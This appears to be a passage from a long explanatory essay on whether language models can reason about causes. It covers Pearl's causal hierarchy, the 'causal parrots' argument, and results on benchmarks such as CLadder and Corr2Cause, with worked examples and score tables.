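The theorem separates the rungs by the information they require, not by how much computation they take. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if we can express only the facts on one rung, no amount of computing time or memory will let us draw conclusions about a higher one. When we have the information, a counterfactual question can be easy to answer. We needed only a few lines of arithmetic to find the 2.2 percent figure in the drug example, whereas a rung-one question about thousands of connected variables might be too hard for any computer.

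Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) compared the rungs more precisely in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, using the problem of deciding whether at least one structural causal model makes a given set of statements true. Solving this problem can test deductions, because a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when no model makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

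They found that adding causal statements doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder. If the statements only compare probabilities or sums of probabilities, the problem is NP-complete on every rung, as hard as a large class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If the statements can also multiply probabilities, the problem on every rung is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. They prove this by translating causal statements into statements about ordinary probabilities, treating a full list of what would happen under each relevant intervention as a single event.

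Statements about many variables often involve sums with a huge number of terms, which mathematicians shorten with the symbol Σ. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) later showed that allowing this symbol makes the problem harder. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) then found that the difficulty can differ between rungs. The table gives the problem's complexity class in each case.

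| What the statements can contain | Rung one | Rung two | Rung three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums and products written out in full | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums shortened with Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Sums and products, shortened with Σ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

The difficulty rises with the rung only in the third row, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the three classes in that row are different. For interventions, a computer can check one action at a time and discard the details before checking the next. Counterfactuals compare what happens under several actions, so the computer may need to keep track of the whole model, which can be exponentially large. When products are also allowed, the problem is already so hard on rung one that counterfactuals make it no harder.

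All these results describe the worst case when the model is unknown. Bläser and Dörfler (2025), in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*, study the case where the graph is fixed in advance, which is closer to how researchers use do-calculus. None of these results measures how hard a typical exam question about causes is, so we can't attribute a language model's low score on counterfactual questions to the rung alone.

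### Three tasks called causal reasoning

Mossé and colleagues describe much of statistics and causal inference as turning problems of learning from evidence into problems of deduction. We choose assumptions, add data, and work out what follows. "Causal reasoning" can therefore refer to three tasks: supplying a causal model, deducing answers from a given model, and finding a model from data.

To supply a model in the drug example, someone has to know that doctors prescribe the drug based on blood pressure and that resistance affects both blood pressure and survival. They may learn this from a textbook or from the doctors, and they can know it without being able to do the calculation.

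Deduction has no rung of its own, and we used it on all three in the drug example. Given the graph and the table of survival rates, a student who knows nothing about medicine could use the adjustment formula to deduce the answers of 25 and 40 percent. But if the graph were missing an arrow, the student could apply the formula perfectly and still get a wrong answer.

Finding a causal model from data means choosing among explanations that no one has already ruled out. For the rumour, this means noticing that the records fit it spreading in either direction, then persuading Ann of something to see whether Cat comes to believe it. A language model that has read about the rumour could report who started it without doing any of this, and one that could plan the experiment might still miscalculate the 82 percent.

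## Which rung does training text belong to?

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem seems to rule out causal knowledge in language models. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A language model's training data are observations.
- Observations alone almost never determine what would follow from an action, or what would have happened otherwise.
- So a language model can't learn the answers to such questions, however large it is and however much data it has.

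Amit Sharma, who studies causal inference at Microsoft, found this convincing at first. On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, Sharma recalls being "quite smug" when ChatGPT appeared, reasoning that causality requires data from interventions and language models learn only from observations.

The premise about what observations can determine is the theorem itself. The premise about training data is true in the sense that text is something we observe, but false if it means that text can only describe observations. A hospital's records are observations of patients, but a medical journal may also report a randomised trial, in which researchers intervened by assigning the treatments.

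### Observing words and observing events

Suppose one system learns from the hospital's records of the drug for resistant patients. Without further assumptions, it can't work out what would happen if everyone took the drug. A second system has never seen a patient's record, but it has read a journal article about a trial that assigned the drug by coin toss. In that trial, 25 percent of patients given the drug survived, compared with 40 percent of the others. The second system can answer the question from what it read.

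A language model learns directly from the distribution of words, meaning how often one piece of text follows another. The events that people write about can have a very different distribution. For example, newspapers report nearly every plane crash and almost no safe landings, so a model that estimated the danger of flying from how often crashes appear in the news would greatly overestimate it. But some articles state how rare crashes are, and a model that learned from those statements could give the right figure.

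The theorem still applies to the process that produces text. If a hundred websites make the same health claim, we can't tell from the websites alone whether one of them persuaded the rest or they all copied a press release. We therefore can't tell what the others would have published if someone had intervened to stop one site from making the claim. Training text belongs to rung one as data about writing, but it can carry information from all three rungs about the world, including about health.

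Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, starts from the philosopher David Hume's view that we only ever see one event following another, and concludes that a computer can't learn to identify causation through image recognition, because there are no images of causation to show it. Text, however, contains many sentences about causation, and the table gives some examples.

| What someone might write | What it reports | Rung |
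|---|---|---|
| "Most patients who took the drug lived." | An observation | One |
| "We tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and a quarter of those who got it lived." | An experiment | Two |
| "Pushing the needle doesn't change the weather." | A causal claim | Two |
| "The storm would have come even without the barometer." | A counterfactual claim | Three |

A report of an action can still be observational data in Pearl's sense. Someone might write, "I had a terrible cold, ate some garlic and felt better two days later." The writer acted, but people tend to try remedies when they feel worst, and most would have improved anyway. A million such posts are no better as evidence than the hospital's records, in which doctors also acted by prescribing the drug. To learn garlic's effect from the posts, a reader would have to know why people ate it and adjust for those reasons.

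Nobody observed the events in the last row either. A counterfactual claim is a conclusion the writer drew from a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) calls data science a "two-body problem" that connects data with reality. Text adds a writer between the two, who has already interpreted reality and may have misunderstood it.

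A million more patient records would not contain the result of a trial or the fact that doctors prescribe the drug based on blood pressure, but a million more articles might contain both. More text still won't supply the trial's result if nobody has run the trial and nothing people have written implies what the result would be.

### Pearl on AI from 2018 to 2026

Pearl's best-known criticism of machine learning dates from 2018, before ChatGPT. He said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that the achievements of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, "amount to just curve fitting". He was thinking of programs that label a picture as a cat or a tiger, and he was very impressed by how many problems such methods had solved. But he thought these methods couldn't answer questions such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" or "What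 if I had finished high school?" without a causal model, and he called this a mathematical fact.

Pearl partly changed his mind after trying ChatGPT. Mackenzie (2023), his co-author on *The Book of Why*, interviewed him for *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, published in the American Statistical Association's magazine that September. Pearl said he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He hadn't allowed for the training data being text that already contained causal information, which a program could cite without any experience of the underlying events. When Mackenzie asked whether AI programs were still on the first rung, Pearl said this had changed, because "text may contain information on levels two and three".

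Pearl had tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held fire? ChatGPT first warned that it is dangerous to shoot people. With more prompting, it said the second rifleman could still have killed the prisoner. Finally, it said the prisoner would still be dead if each rifleman always obeys the signal and one shot is enough. Pearl gave this last answer an A+.

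He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that it "won't generalize" and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

One conversation is weak evidence either way. The puzzle and its answer had been in print for five years, so ChatGPT may have been recalling them. Pearl took ChatGPT's need for help as a sign that something was missing, and later said he'd had to keep repeating assumptions that a reader could have derived from the story. But a careful lawyer might also want to confirm that the second rifleman always obeys before saying what would have happened.

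In the same interview, Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program learns from its own moves, which are interventions, but in his view it learns nothing from them about a move it hasn't tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has tried only separately. His view is too strict for chess, since programs rate moves in positions that weren't in their training. The objection is stronger for actions in the world, where the program isn't given a complete set of rules.

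In spring 2024, in the Causal Bandits Podcast episode *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, Pearl explained how he thought language models get around the ladder of causation. In his view, they copy the causal models of the people who wrote the articles they were trained on, and when no article matches the question, they mix several people's models into a "salad of associations". He said he didn't know how this mixing works, but insisted that copying a model of the world from somebody is different from learning it from data.

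In Peterman's *Turing Award Winner*, another podcast interview, Pearl said that language models do not violate the ladder's restrictions, because their input includes information from the higher rungs, though it is biased by the authors' opinions. In 2023 he had said that the restrictions no longer held. The later version is better, because the theorem never ruled out answering a rung-two question with rung-two information.

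In January 2026, Pearl told Sam Harris in the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* that language models are a step towards human-level AI, but that scaling them up won't overcome certain mathematical limits. He gave the example of hospital data, saying that today's models mostly read doctors' conclusions about treatments rather than the data themselves. When Harris asked why developers couldn't put in the data as well, Pearl replied that the ladder's limits would then apply, because nobody can get causation from correlation.

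That is correct for a system that has only the data. But a language model that has read the medical literature may know that doctors prescribe the drug based on blood pressure alone, and that resistance affects both blood pressure and survival. These facts give it a causal graph. With the graph and the hospital's records, it could use the adjustment formula to work out how many patients would survive if everyone took the drug, even if the answer doesn't appear in any article or in the records. This is Pearl's method, with the assumptions taken from text. A given model might choose the wrong graph or make a mistake in the calculation, but the ladder doesn't rule out a correct answer.

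### Causal parrots and the meta-SCM

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) expresses the idea of copied causal knowledge mathematically. Its example comes from a 2012 article, which reported that countries where people eat more chocolate also win more Nobel Prizes per person, with a correlation of 0.791, where 1 would be perfect. Wealth is a more plausible cause of the prizes than chocolate, because rich countries can afford both chocolate and research.

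In a simplified version, a fair coin decides whether each country is wealthy, and two more fair coins, U₁ and U₂, stand for everything else:

Chocolate ← 1 if Wealth = 1 and U₁ = 1, otherwise 0

Prizes ← 1 if Wealth = 1 and U₂ = 1, otherwise 0

A quarter of all countries win many prizes. Every country that eats a lot of chocolate is wealthy, so half of those countries win many prizes, compared with a sixth of the rest. If a world government made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share of countries with many prizes would still be a quarter, because the equation for prizes doesn't include chocolate.

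The researchers then define a second model, with a single variable W. The value of W is the causal graph of the first model, which has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, but none between chocolate and prizes. An encyclopedia article that explains the correlation is a real-world example of W. Anyone who reads it learns that chocolate doesn't affect prizes, and can therefore write:

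P(Prizes = 1 | do(Chocolate = 1)) = P(Prizes = 1) = 1/4

The reader has answered a question about an intervention after observing only W and the share of countries with many prizes. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a *meta-SCM*. An SCM is meta relative to another if observations of the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. They describe this as a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, although the theorem remains true. Answering questions about interventions still requires causal assumptions, and here the data contain them.

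Real texts disagree, so W varies between them. Suppose that 90 of 100 articles say wealth explains the correlation, and ten say chocolate sharpens the mind. A model trained to predict these articles would learn that "wealth" usually follows a question about why countries that eat more chocolate win more prizes. Its answer would be right because most of the writers were right. If 90 of the articles had credited chocolate instead, the same training would have made the model equally confident in the wrong answer.

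Zečević and colleagues call these regularities "correlations of causal facts" and conjecture that they explain every success of language models on causal questions. Stated formally, the conjecture is that a model gives the right causal answer if and only if that answer minimises its training error. Informally, they say that a model answers correctly only because the fact was in its training data, and that it recites causal knowledge like a parrot.

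The formula is weaker than the verbal claim because it doesn't require recitation. A network that worked out an answer from other facts might also reduce its training error. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the conjecture. To do so, they would have to identify the meta-SCM behind the training data and show that causal facts are the best answers for reducing the training error, which they consider more or less infeasible. They tested only whether models give the right causal facts. A model that understood causes would give them too, so correct answers can't show that a model is a parrot.

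### What the parrots got right and wrong

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of their tests when the models had no worked examples to follow. The German company Aleph Alpha made Luminous, and Meta made OPT.

| Test | Questions | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics | 36 | 61 | 11 | 19 | 92 |
| Chains of causes, with letters | 20 | 45 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
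| Chains of causes, with words | 15 | 33 | 47 | 27 | 87 |

A typical chain question states that A causes B and B causes C, and asks whether A causes C. Worked examples raised GPT-3's score on the letter chains to 100 percent. They also raised Luminous to 75 percent and OPT to 80 percent, but mainly because these models began giving the same answer to nearly every question, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 75 percent.

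One of the physics questions was whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The three older models all chose the metal. But when the prompt said that this "is what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence by saying that they weigh the same. The extra words contain no information about metal or feathers, but they resemble the way writers introduce a correction. GPT-3 may have had both the popular mistake and its correction available and produced whichever fitted the wording.

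The researchers also asked about every pair of variables in six small causal graphs, such as one about smoking and cancer. GPT-4 did about as badly as GPT-3, whose graphs could change a lot with the wording of the questions.

Then they built a program that was close to a real parrot. They took 16,567 pairs of causes and effects from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and wrote each pair as sentences in both the right and the wrong direction. To answer a question, the program found the most similar sentence and checked whether it was one of the true ones. When asked in five different wordings whether driving style affects fuel use, it correctly answered yes to four, mostly by matching the question to the fact that driving causes a lack of fuel. The fifth wording was closest to the reversed sentence, that a lack of fuel causes driving, so the program answered no. Overall, it did about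 as well as GPT-3 when GPT-3 was asked directly.

That result makes the parrot theory quite plausible for GPT-3, but it's less plausible for GPT-4. A model that only recites should do best with familiar causes and badly with invented ones. Six of the word chains used made-up concepts (Quab, Blaong and Wahrg). GPT-3 got none of these right without worked examples, but GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4's only two mistakes were in chains that included real concepts, such as rising temperatures and melting poles, and the researchers think its prior knowledge was partly responsible.

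Another of GPT-4's failures also doesn't look like recitation. One of the six graphs is a standard example in AI textbooks, in which an earthquake or a burglary sets off an alarm and the neighbours John and Mary phone the owner. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John and Mary, so it couldn't say whether they would call. A model reciting from memory might have repeated the textbook's account instead.

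Six questions is a very small sample, and earlier versions of the physics questions and the letter chains may have been in GPT-4's training data. The prompts for the letter chains also state all the necessary facts, so the model only has to deduce the conclusion. The chains show that GPT-4 could use the word "causes" with new concepts, but not that its knowledge of real causes generalises.

A better test would require a model to combine facts in a way that nobody has written about. For example, could a barometer sealed in an airtight jam jar be used to predict a storm? A model that relied on the association between barometers and storms would answer yes, but the correct answer is no, because barometers respond to the air around them and an airtight jar keeps the outside pressure out. A model that combined those two facts to reach the correct answer would have copied its premises from text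 but worked out the conclusion itself. Studdiford and Lupyan's question about the soup that isn't on the stove is similar, and GPT-5.2 did better than people on such problems.

Pearl gives a reason to think pure recitation can't go very far. He told Peterman that the number of causal questions grows so fast with the number of variables that a program storing every answer would need an impossible amount of memory. For instance, a system with ten variables that can each be 0 or 1 has about 197,000 questions of the form "How likely is this variable to be 1 if someone sets these others to these values?", because each of the other nine can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. Pearl concludes that a program which could fake causal understanding on all such questions would actually understand causation.

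He adds that language models avoid the problem by copying answers from the internet. But they can copy an answer only if somebody has posted it, or something close to it. If a model correctly answered many questions about systems that researchers had just invented, copying would not be a good explanation.

### Recalled causal knowledge

Sharma helped run one of the first large studies of causal reasoning in language models, led by Emre Kıcıman at Microsoft and published in 2023. Its best-known test used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Researchers had collected the pairs to test algorithms that infer which of two variables is the cause from measurements of both. Kıcıman and colleagues gave the language models only the variables' names.

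*Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* (Wu and Yu, 2025) reports that GPT-4 got 97 percent of the pairs right, better than the existing algorithms. GPT-4 also scored 92 percent on a test of counterfactuals and 86 percent for identifying necessary and sufficient causes in a described situation.

The comparison with the algorithms is uneven because they had measurements but didn't know what the variables meant, while GPT-4 relied entirely on knowing what they meant. A person could also say without data that higher altitude makes the air colder and that cooling the air doesn't change the altitude. The test therefore measures how much a model knows about causes, not whether it can discover them. That knowledge is still useful for drawing causal graphs.

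Zečević and colleagues argue that the result doesn't even show that GPT-4 knows causes. They consider the high scores meaningless because the creators of the pairs don't guarantee that all the official answers are right, and because some pairs are odd. One pair is the week in which somebody tested cows' milk and the amount of protein in the milk.

That goes too far. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so GPT-4 must have had some source of information about the answers. But if some of the doubtful answers are wrong, a model that gave the correct answers should sometimes differ from them. Near-perfect agreement would be easier to explain if the official answers were in the model's training data.

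Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the published dataset by giving them part of it and asking them to fill in the rest. GPT-4 reproduced enough to show that the dataset had been in its training data. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 recalled its answers from the dataset, since a model can have read the list of pairs and also know about the things in them, but nobody can tell which it relied on from its 97 percent accuracy alone. Zečević and colleagues note that Kıcıman and colleagues accepted correlations of causal facts as a reasonable explanation of their results.

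Chi and colleagues built the CausalProbe-2024 benchmark from recent news, which avoids this problem. Models scored lower on it than on earlier benchmarks, which suggests that recall had raised some of the earlier scores. But the causes of a new event are usually familiar. Someone who has never heard of a particular flood still knows that heavy rain causes floods. The models may therefore answer correctly by applying causal knowledge they already had to new cases. This takes more than recitation, but it doesn't require discovering a cause that nobody had written about.

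### Is there a permanent causal ceiling?

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues that language models have a "causal ceiling" at rung one. The argument relies on *Granger causality*. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other better than the other's past alone. By this definition, a falling barometer needle may well Granger-cause storms. Pearl regards Granger causality as correlation with an order in time, which puts it on rung one.

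Bai argues that next-token prediction is a form of Granger inference, since the model uses earlier tokens to predict later ones. Bai therefore concludes that a model trained only on "passive Level-1 corpora" can't perform genuine interventions or counterfactual reasoning. Reinforcement learning and search may improve its answers, but on this view they only help it imitate the causal reasoning in human writing, and people would always have to supply the causal assumptions.

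This argument treats relations between words as if they were relations between events. In the sentence "The storm came because the pressure fell", the word "storm" helps to predict the word "pressure", so in Granger's sense the earlier word causes the later one. But the sentence means that the fall in pressure caused the storm, and a model can learn that from how people use "because". Limits on what word order reveals about the causes of words therefore do not prevent a model from learning about the causes of storms from sentences.

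Bai also accepts that human writing contains patterns of reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals, which is hard to reconcile with calling that writing Level-1 data. People have often already published the causal assumptions they are supposed to add.

Wu and Yu reach almost the opposite conclusion. They write that GPT-4 easily crossed all three rungs and, in a sense, disproved Pearl's claim that AI based on correlation is stuck on the first. They say that ChatGPT learns only correlations between pieces of text, which they assign to rung one, but still answers questions from rungs two and three.

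If that account were complete, GPT-4 would be a counterexample to a proved theorem. But it omits something Wu and Yu themselves point out, that the text already contains causal information. Like Bai, they assume that correlations between words are rung-one knowledge of the world. This assumption leads Bai to wrongly deny that models can do what they sometimes do, and Wu and Yu to wrongly think that models have done something impossible under Pearl's hierarchy.

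Wu and Yu also overstate Pearl's concession. They write that he admitted in 2023 that his idea of the ladder was mistaken. He said only that its restrictions didn't apply to text, and he then denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. Wu and Yu's conclusion is more cautious than their headline claim. They think GPT-4 displays causal ability without clearly having it, that people still need structural causal models for serious decisions, and that language models could help draw the causal graphs. They also allow that causal inference may itself be a very abstract kind of pattern recognition.

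In 2018 it was reasonable to infer from Pearl's criticism that no system built by fitting curves would give sensible answers about banning cigarettes unless someone equipped it with a causal model. GPT-4 gave such answers even though nobody had programmed a causal graph into it, which refuted that inference but not the causal hierarchy itself.

Training text still limits what a model can conclude about causes, but the model can go beyond rung one and beyond what people have already written. Suppose one paper reports that a drug lowers the level of some enzyme, another reports that too much of the enzyme causes headaches, and no one has connected the two. A model that has read both could be the first to suggest that the drug might relieve headaches. It couldn't be sure, because the drug might also cause headaches in some other way, and if no one had checked, more reading wouldn't settle the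 question.

Pearl would therefore test language models on this kind of question. He told Peterman that the real test is to show a system raw data about patients, give it some experiments to run and see what it learns without access to articles on the internet. He doubts that today's models could do it. The test is hard, since human scientists would also do badly if they had never read anyone else's work. But Pearl points out that babies learn which toys make a noise by playing with them, long before they can read. Bai's ceiling wouldn't apply to a language model that did the same, because it would no longer be learning only from passive text.

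## Reasoning from a causal model given in the prompt

Pearl's test would require a language model to find causes itself. An easier test states the causal graph and all the necessary probabilities in the prompt, so that the answer follows by deduction and arithmetic. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls such tests closed, because the question contains all the information a language model needs. Closed tests cover only one of the three tasks called causal reasoning, which is deducing answers from a causal model. They don't cover supplying a causal model or finding one from data.

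### From a story to a number

The following question is in the style of CLadder, the best-known closed test. In an imaginary world, half the people are vulnerable to a disease and the other half are strong. Vulnerability affects whether people get vaccinated and whether they die. Vaccination also affects whether they die, and there are no other causes. Among vulnerable people, 8 percent die if vaccinated and 12 percent if not. Among strong people, 1 percent die if vaccinated and 2 percent if not. Does getting vaccinated make people more likely to die?

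The story gives us the graph. Vulnerability (Z) has arrows to vaccination (X) and death (Y), and vaccination has an arrow to death. The question is on rung two, because it asks how the death rate would change if everyone got the vaccine instead of no one. Vulnerability is a confounder, so we use the adjustment formula:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = Σ_z P(z) [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z)]

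With the numbers from the story, this is 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.12) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.025. The vaccine lowers the death rate by 2.5 percentage points, from 7 to 4.5 percent, so the answer is no.

The question could also include a misleading comparison. Suppose 90 percent of vulnerable people and 20 percent of strong people get vaccinated. Most vaccinated people are then vulnerable, so 6.7 percent of the vaccinated die, compared with 3.1 percent of the unvaccinated. Someone who compared only these two figures would wrongly conclude that the vaccine kills people.

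A rung-three version of the question is whether the people who got vaccinated would have been more likely to die without the vaccine. Of 1,000 people, 550 get vaccinated, and 450 of those are vulnerable. Among the vaccinated, 37 die, and 56 would have died without the vaccine. This counterfactual uses the same death rates as the rung-two question, but weights them by the make-up of the vaccinated group.

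### CLadder in 2023

*CLADDER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate such questions. The program picks a graph with three or four yes-or-no variables and a type of question, uses Pearl's rules to find the formula and the correct answer, then fills sentence templates with names from a story. The main version of the benchmark has 10,112 questions, with 3,160 on each of the first two rungs and 3,792 on the third. Half of the correct answers are yes.

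Rung-one questions ask, for example, whether observing one thing makes another more likely. Rung-two questions ask about the effect of an action or which variables to adjust for. Some rung-three questions, like the one above, are about people who received a treatment. Others ask what would have happened if X had been different, or whether an effect passes through an intermediate variable, as smoking's effect on cancer passes through tar.

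Many of the stories come from well-known books on causality, which are probably in language models' training data. Jin and colleagues therefore added "anti-commonsense" versions, in which playing card games might affect how long people live, and nonsense versions, in which "zory" affects "qixy". A model that only recalled causal facts would do badly on both.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each rung. Guessing would score about 50 percent, and an expert who tried 50 of the questions got 82 percent right.

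| Model | Rung one | Rung two | Rung three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step prompt | 83.4 | 67.5 | 62.1 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 did about as well with nonsense words (63.1 percent) as with ordinary stories (62.3 percent), so it wasn't relying much on recalled facts. But it was only 12 points better than guessing, so it had little success that recall could have explained.

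The step-by-step prompt had GPT-4 extract the graph, name the type of question, write the question in symbols, collect the numbers, derive a formula and calculate the answer. This raised accuracy by 20 points on rung one but by less than 2 points on rung three.

### Later models on the three rungs

Newer models do much better. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, tested 13 models on 1,000 CLadder questions with ordinary stories. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each question with unrelated effects or random four-letter words, and checked the rewrites by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

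| Model | Rung one | Rung two | Rung three | All, ordinary words | All, nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.3 | 72.6 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 90.9 | 70.1 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 85.8 | 76.1 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| o3-mini | 96.8 | 88.3 | 74.6 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 86.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.9 |

The small differences between the last two columns are evidence that these models don't merely recite causal facts. Nobody has written about whether "xacx" causes "msad", but o3-mini did slightly better with such words than with real ones.

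Eleven of the 13 models scored lowest on rung three. Shrestha and colleagues find this unsurprising because counterfactual questions are inherently more complex. But the vaccine example shows that a rung-three question may need only different weights, so the lower scores could also come from unfamiliar wording or longer formulas.

Other tests found similar or higher scores. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 92.2 percent for o3-mini and 89.0 percent for OpenAI's o1 on 100 CLadder questions.

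### Reading, causal inference or arithmetic?

Zhao and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell why a model failed from its final answers alone. A wrong answer to the vaccine question could come from misreading the story, choosing the wrong formula or getting the arithmetic wrong.

Jin and colleagues checked the steps that GPT-4 wrote out. It found nearly all the arrows in the graphs, and its arithmetic was right 99 percent of the time, but its formula was right only 53 percent of the time. It also often misidentified the type of question, especially on rung three, and made many mistakes when collecting the numbers.

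With this prompt, GPT-4 answered 70 percent of questions correctly but got only 53 percent of the formulas right. A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, or because a mistake doesn't change the sign of the result. Jin and colleagues' illustration of the prompt contains such a mistake. It assigns the death rates in a vaccine story to the wrong groups, so the vaccine appears to lower the death rate by 2.1 points instead of 3.9, but the final answer is still correct.

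Shrestha and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o by their main cause. In 42 cases the model misunderstood the causal relationships in the question, and in 27 it used the wrong formula. In 23 it gave an intuitive answer without calculating, and in 8 it extracted the wrong numbers. The smaller GPT-4o mini gave intuitive answers more often, in 40 cases out of 100.

If the main problem is choosing a formula, a calculator shouldn't help much. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model used Python mostly for simple calculations. The model got 76 percent of 100 CLadder questions right, compared to 75 percent with the step-by-step prompt.

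Having a program do the causal step helps much more. Shrestha and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write code for DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, and then to answer using the program's result. This raised its accuracy from 82.0 to 90.8 percent overall, and from 70.1 to 92.5 percent on rung-three questions with ordinary words. The step-by-step prompt that had helped GPT-4 in 2023 lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 79.6 percent.

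GPT-4o and the library together produced the gain from code. GPT-4o still had to turn a story into a graph and a well-posed question, which is an important part of causal inference in practice. But the prompt included an example program for each rung, so GPT-4o may have succeeded partly by adapting the examples.

### Can a model do well without using the graph?

By October 2026, the best reasoning models scored above 90 percent on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, using 9,866 new questions generated with the CLadder program. But they argue that such scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning because the questions contain shortcuts.

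They trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It got 87 percent right. It was always right on one type of question, because the correct answer to that type is always no. We can answer many questions about the effect of an action just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the vaccine question, for instance, we could compare the first two death rates, 8 and 12 percent, and ignore everything else.

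Language models can learn these shortcuts too. Four small models scored between 52 and 64 percent before training on 16,000 CLadder questions with answers, and above 94 percent afterward. When the researchers removed the causal graph from the questions they gave to five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although in principle many of the questions can't be answered without the graph. The researchers conclude that the leading models most likely learned the shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data.

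The audit shows that a high CLadder score doesn't prove that a model reasons from the graph, but its explanation for the high scores is less certain. CLadder's program works out which probabilities the formula needs and states those, so a reader can infer much of the method from which probabilities are given. For example, if a question states separate death rates for vulnerable and strong people, we can guess that we should average over the two groups. A capable model might make the same guess without having seen CLadder before.

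Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that their models had memorised CLadder questions word for word, but their check couldn't rule out that the models had learned patterns common to all the questions.

A better test would change the graph so that the right answer changes while the numbers stay the same. Suppose that, in the vaccine story, vaccination affects who becomes vulnerable, instead of vulnerability affecting who gets vaccinated. There is then no confounder, and part of the vaccine's effect comes through making people vulnerable. We should compare the overall death rates, which are 6.7 percent with the vaccine and 3.1 percent without it, so the vaccine makes people more likely to die. A model that ignored the direction of the arrow between vaccination and vulnerability could not get both versions right, except by luck.

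Clarke and colleagues also found that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a benchmark devoted to counterfactuals.

### Which causal claims follow from correlations?

The prompts in Corr2Cause, another benchmark from Zhijing Jin's group, state which variables correlate and which are independent, but not the causal graph. The model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. The claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph that fits those facts, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes. This is still deduction, because the model doesn't have to find the correlations in data.

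For example, two dice are independent, but each correlates with their sum. The only graph that fits these facts has an arrow from each die to the sum. If the sum affected either die, the two dice would correlate. So the facts imply that the first die affects the sum. In the earlier rumour example, the correlations don't imply that Ann influenced Bob, because they would be the same if the rumour had started with Cat.

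*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) reports that the benchmark has more than 200,000 questions and that the 17 models first tested on it did little better than chance. Further training helped only on questions that closely resembled the training examples. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) gives the results as F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and rarely accepts invalid ones. After training on the benchmark, RoBERTa, a small model, scored 94.7, but only 55.5 when the questions were paraphrased. GPT-3's score fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the variables were renamed. These changes don't affect which claims are valid, so the models had mostly learned patterns in the wording.

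Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested newer reasoning models without any such training. Their prompts described the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, or that become independent once we know the values of others.
2. Look for two unlinked variables that are both linked to a third, like the two dice and their sum. Point both arrows at the third, unless knowing its value was what made the two independent, as with Ann, Bob and Cat.
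3. Add any other arrows that must follow.
4. Check whether the claim is true in every graph that remains.

The researchers first put all four steps in one prompt, then gave each step its own prompt.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 |

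Accuracy would be misleading here because only about 15 percent of the claims are valid. A model that rejected every claim would be right about 85 percent of the time but have an F1 score of zero.

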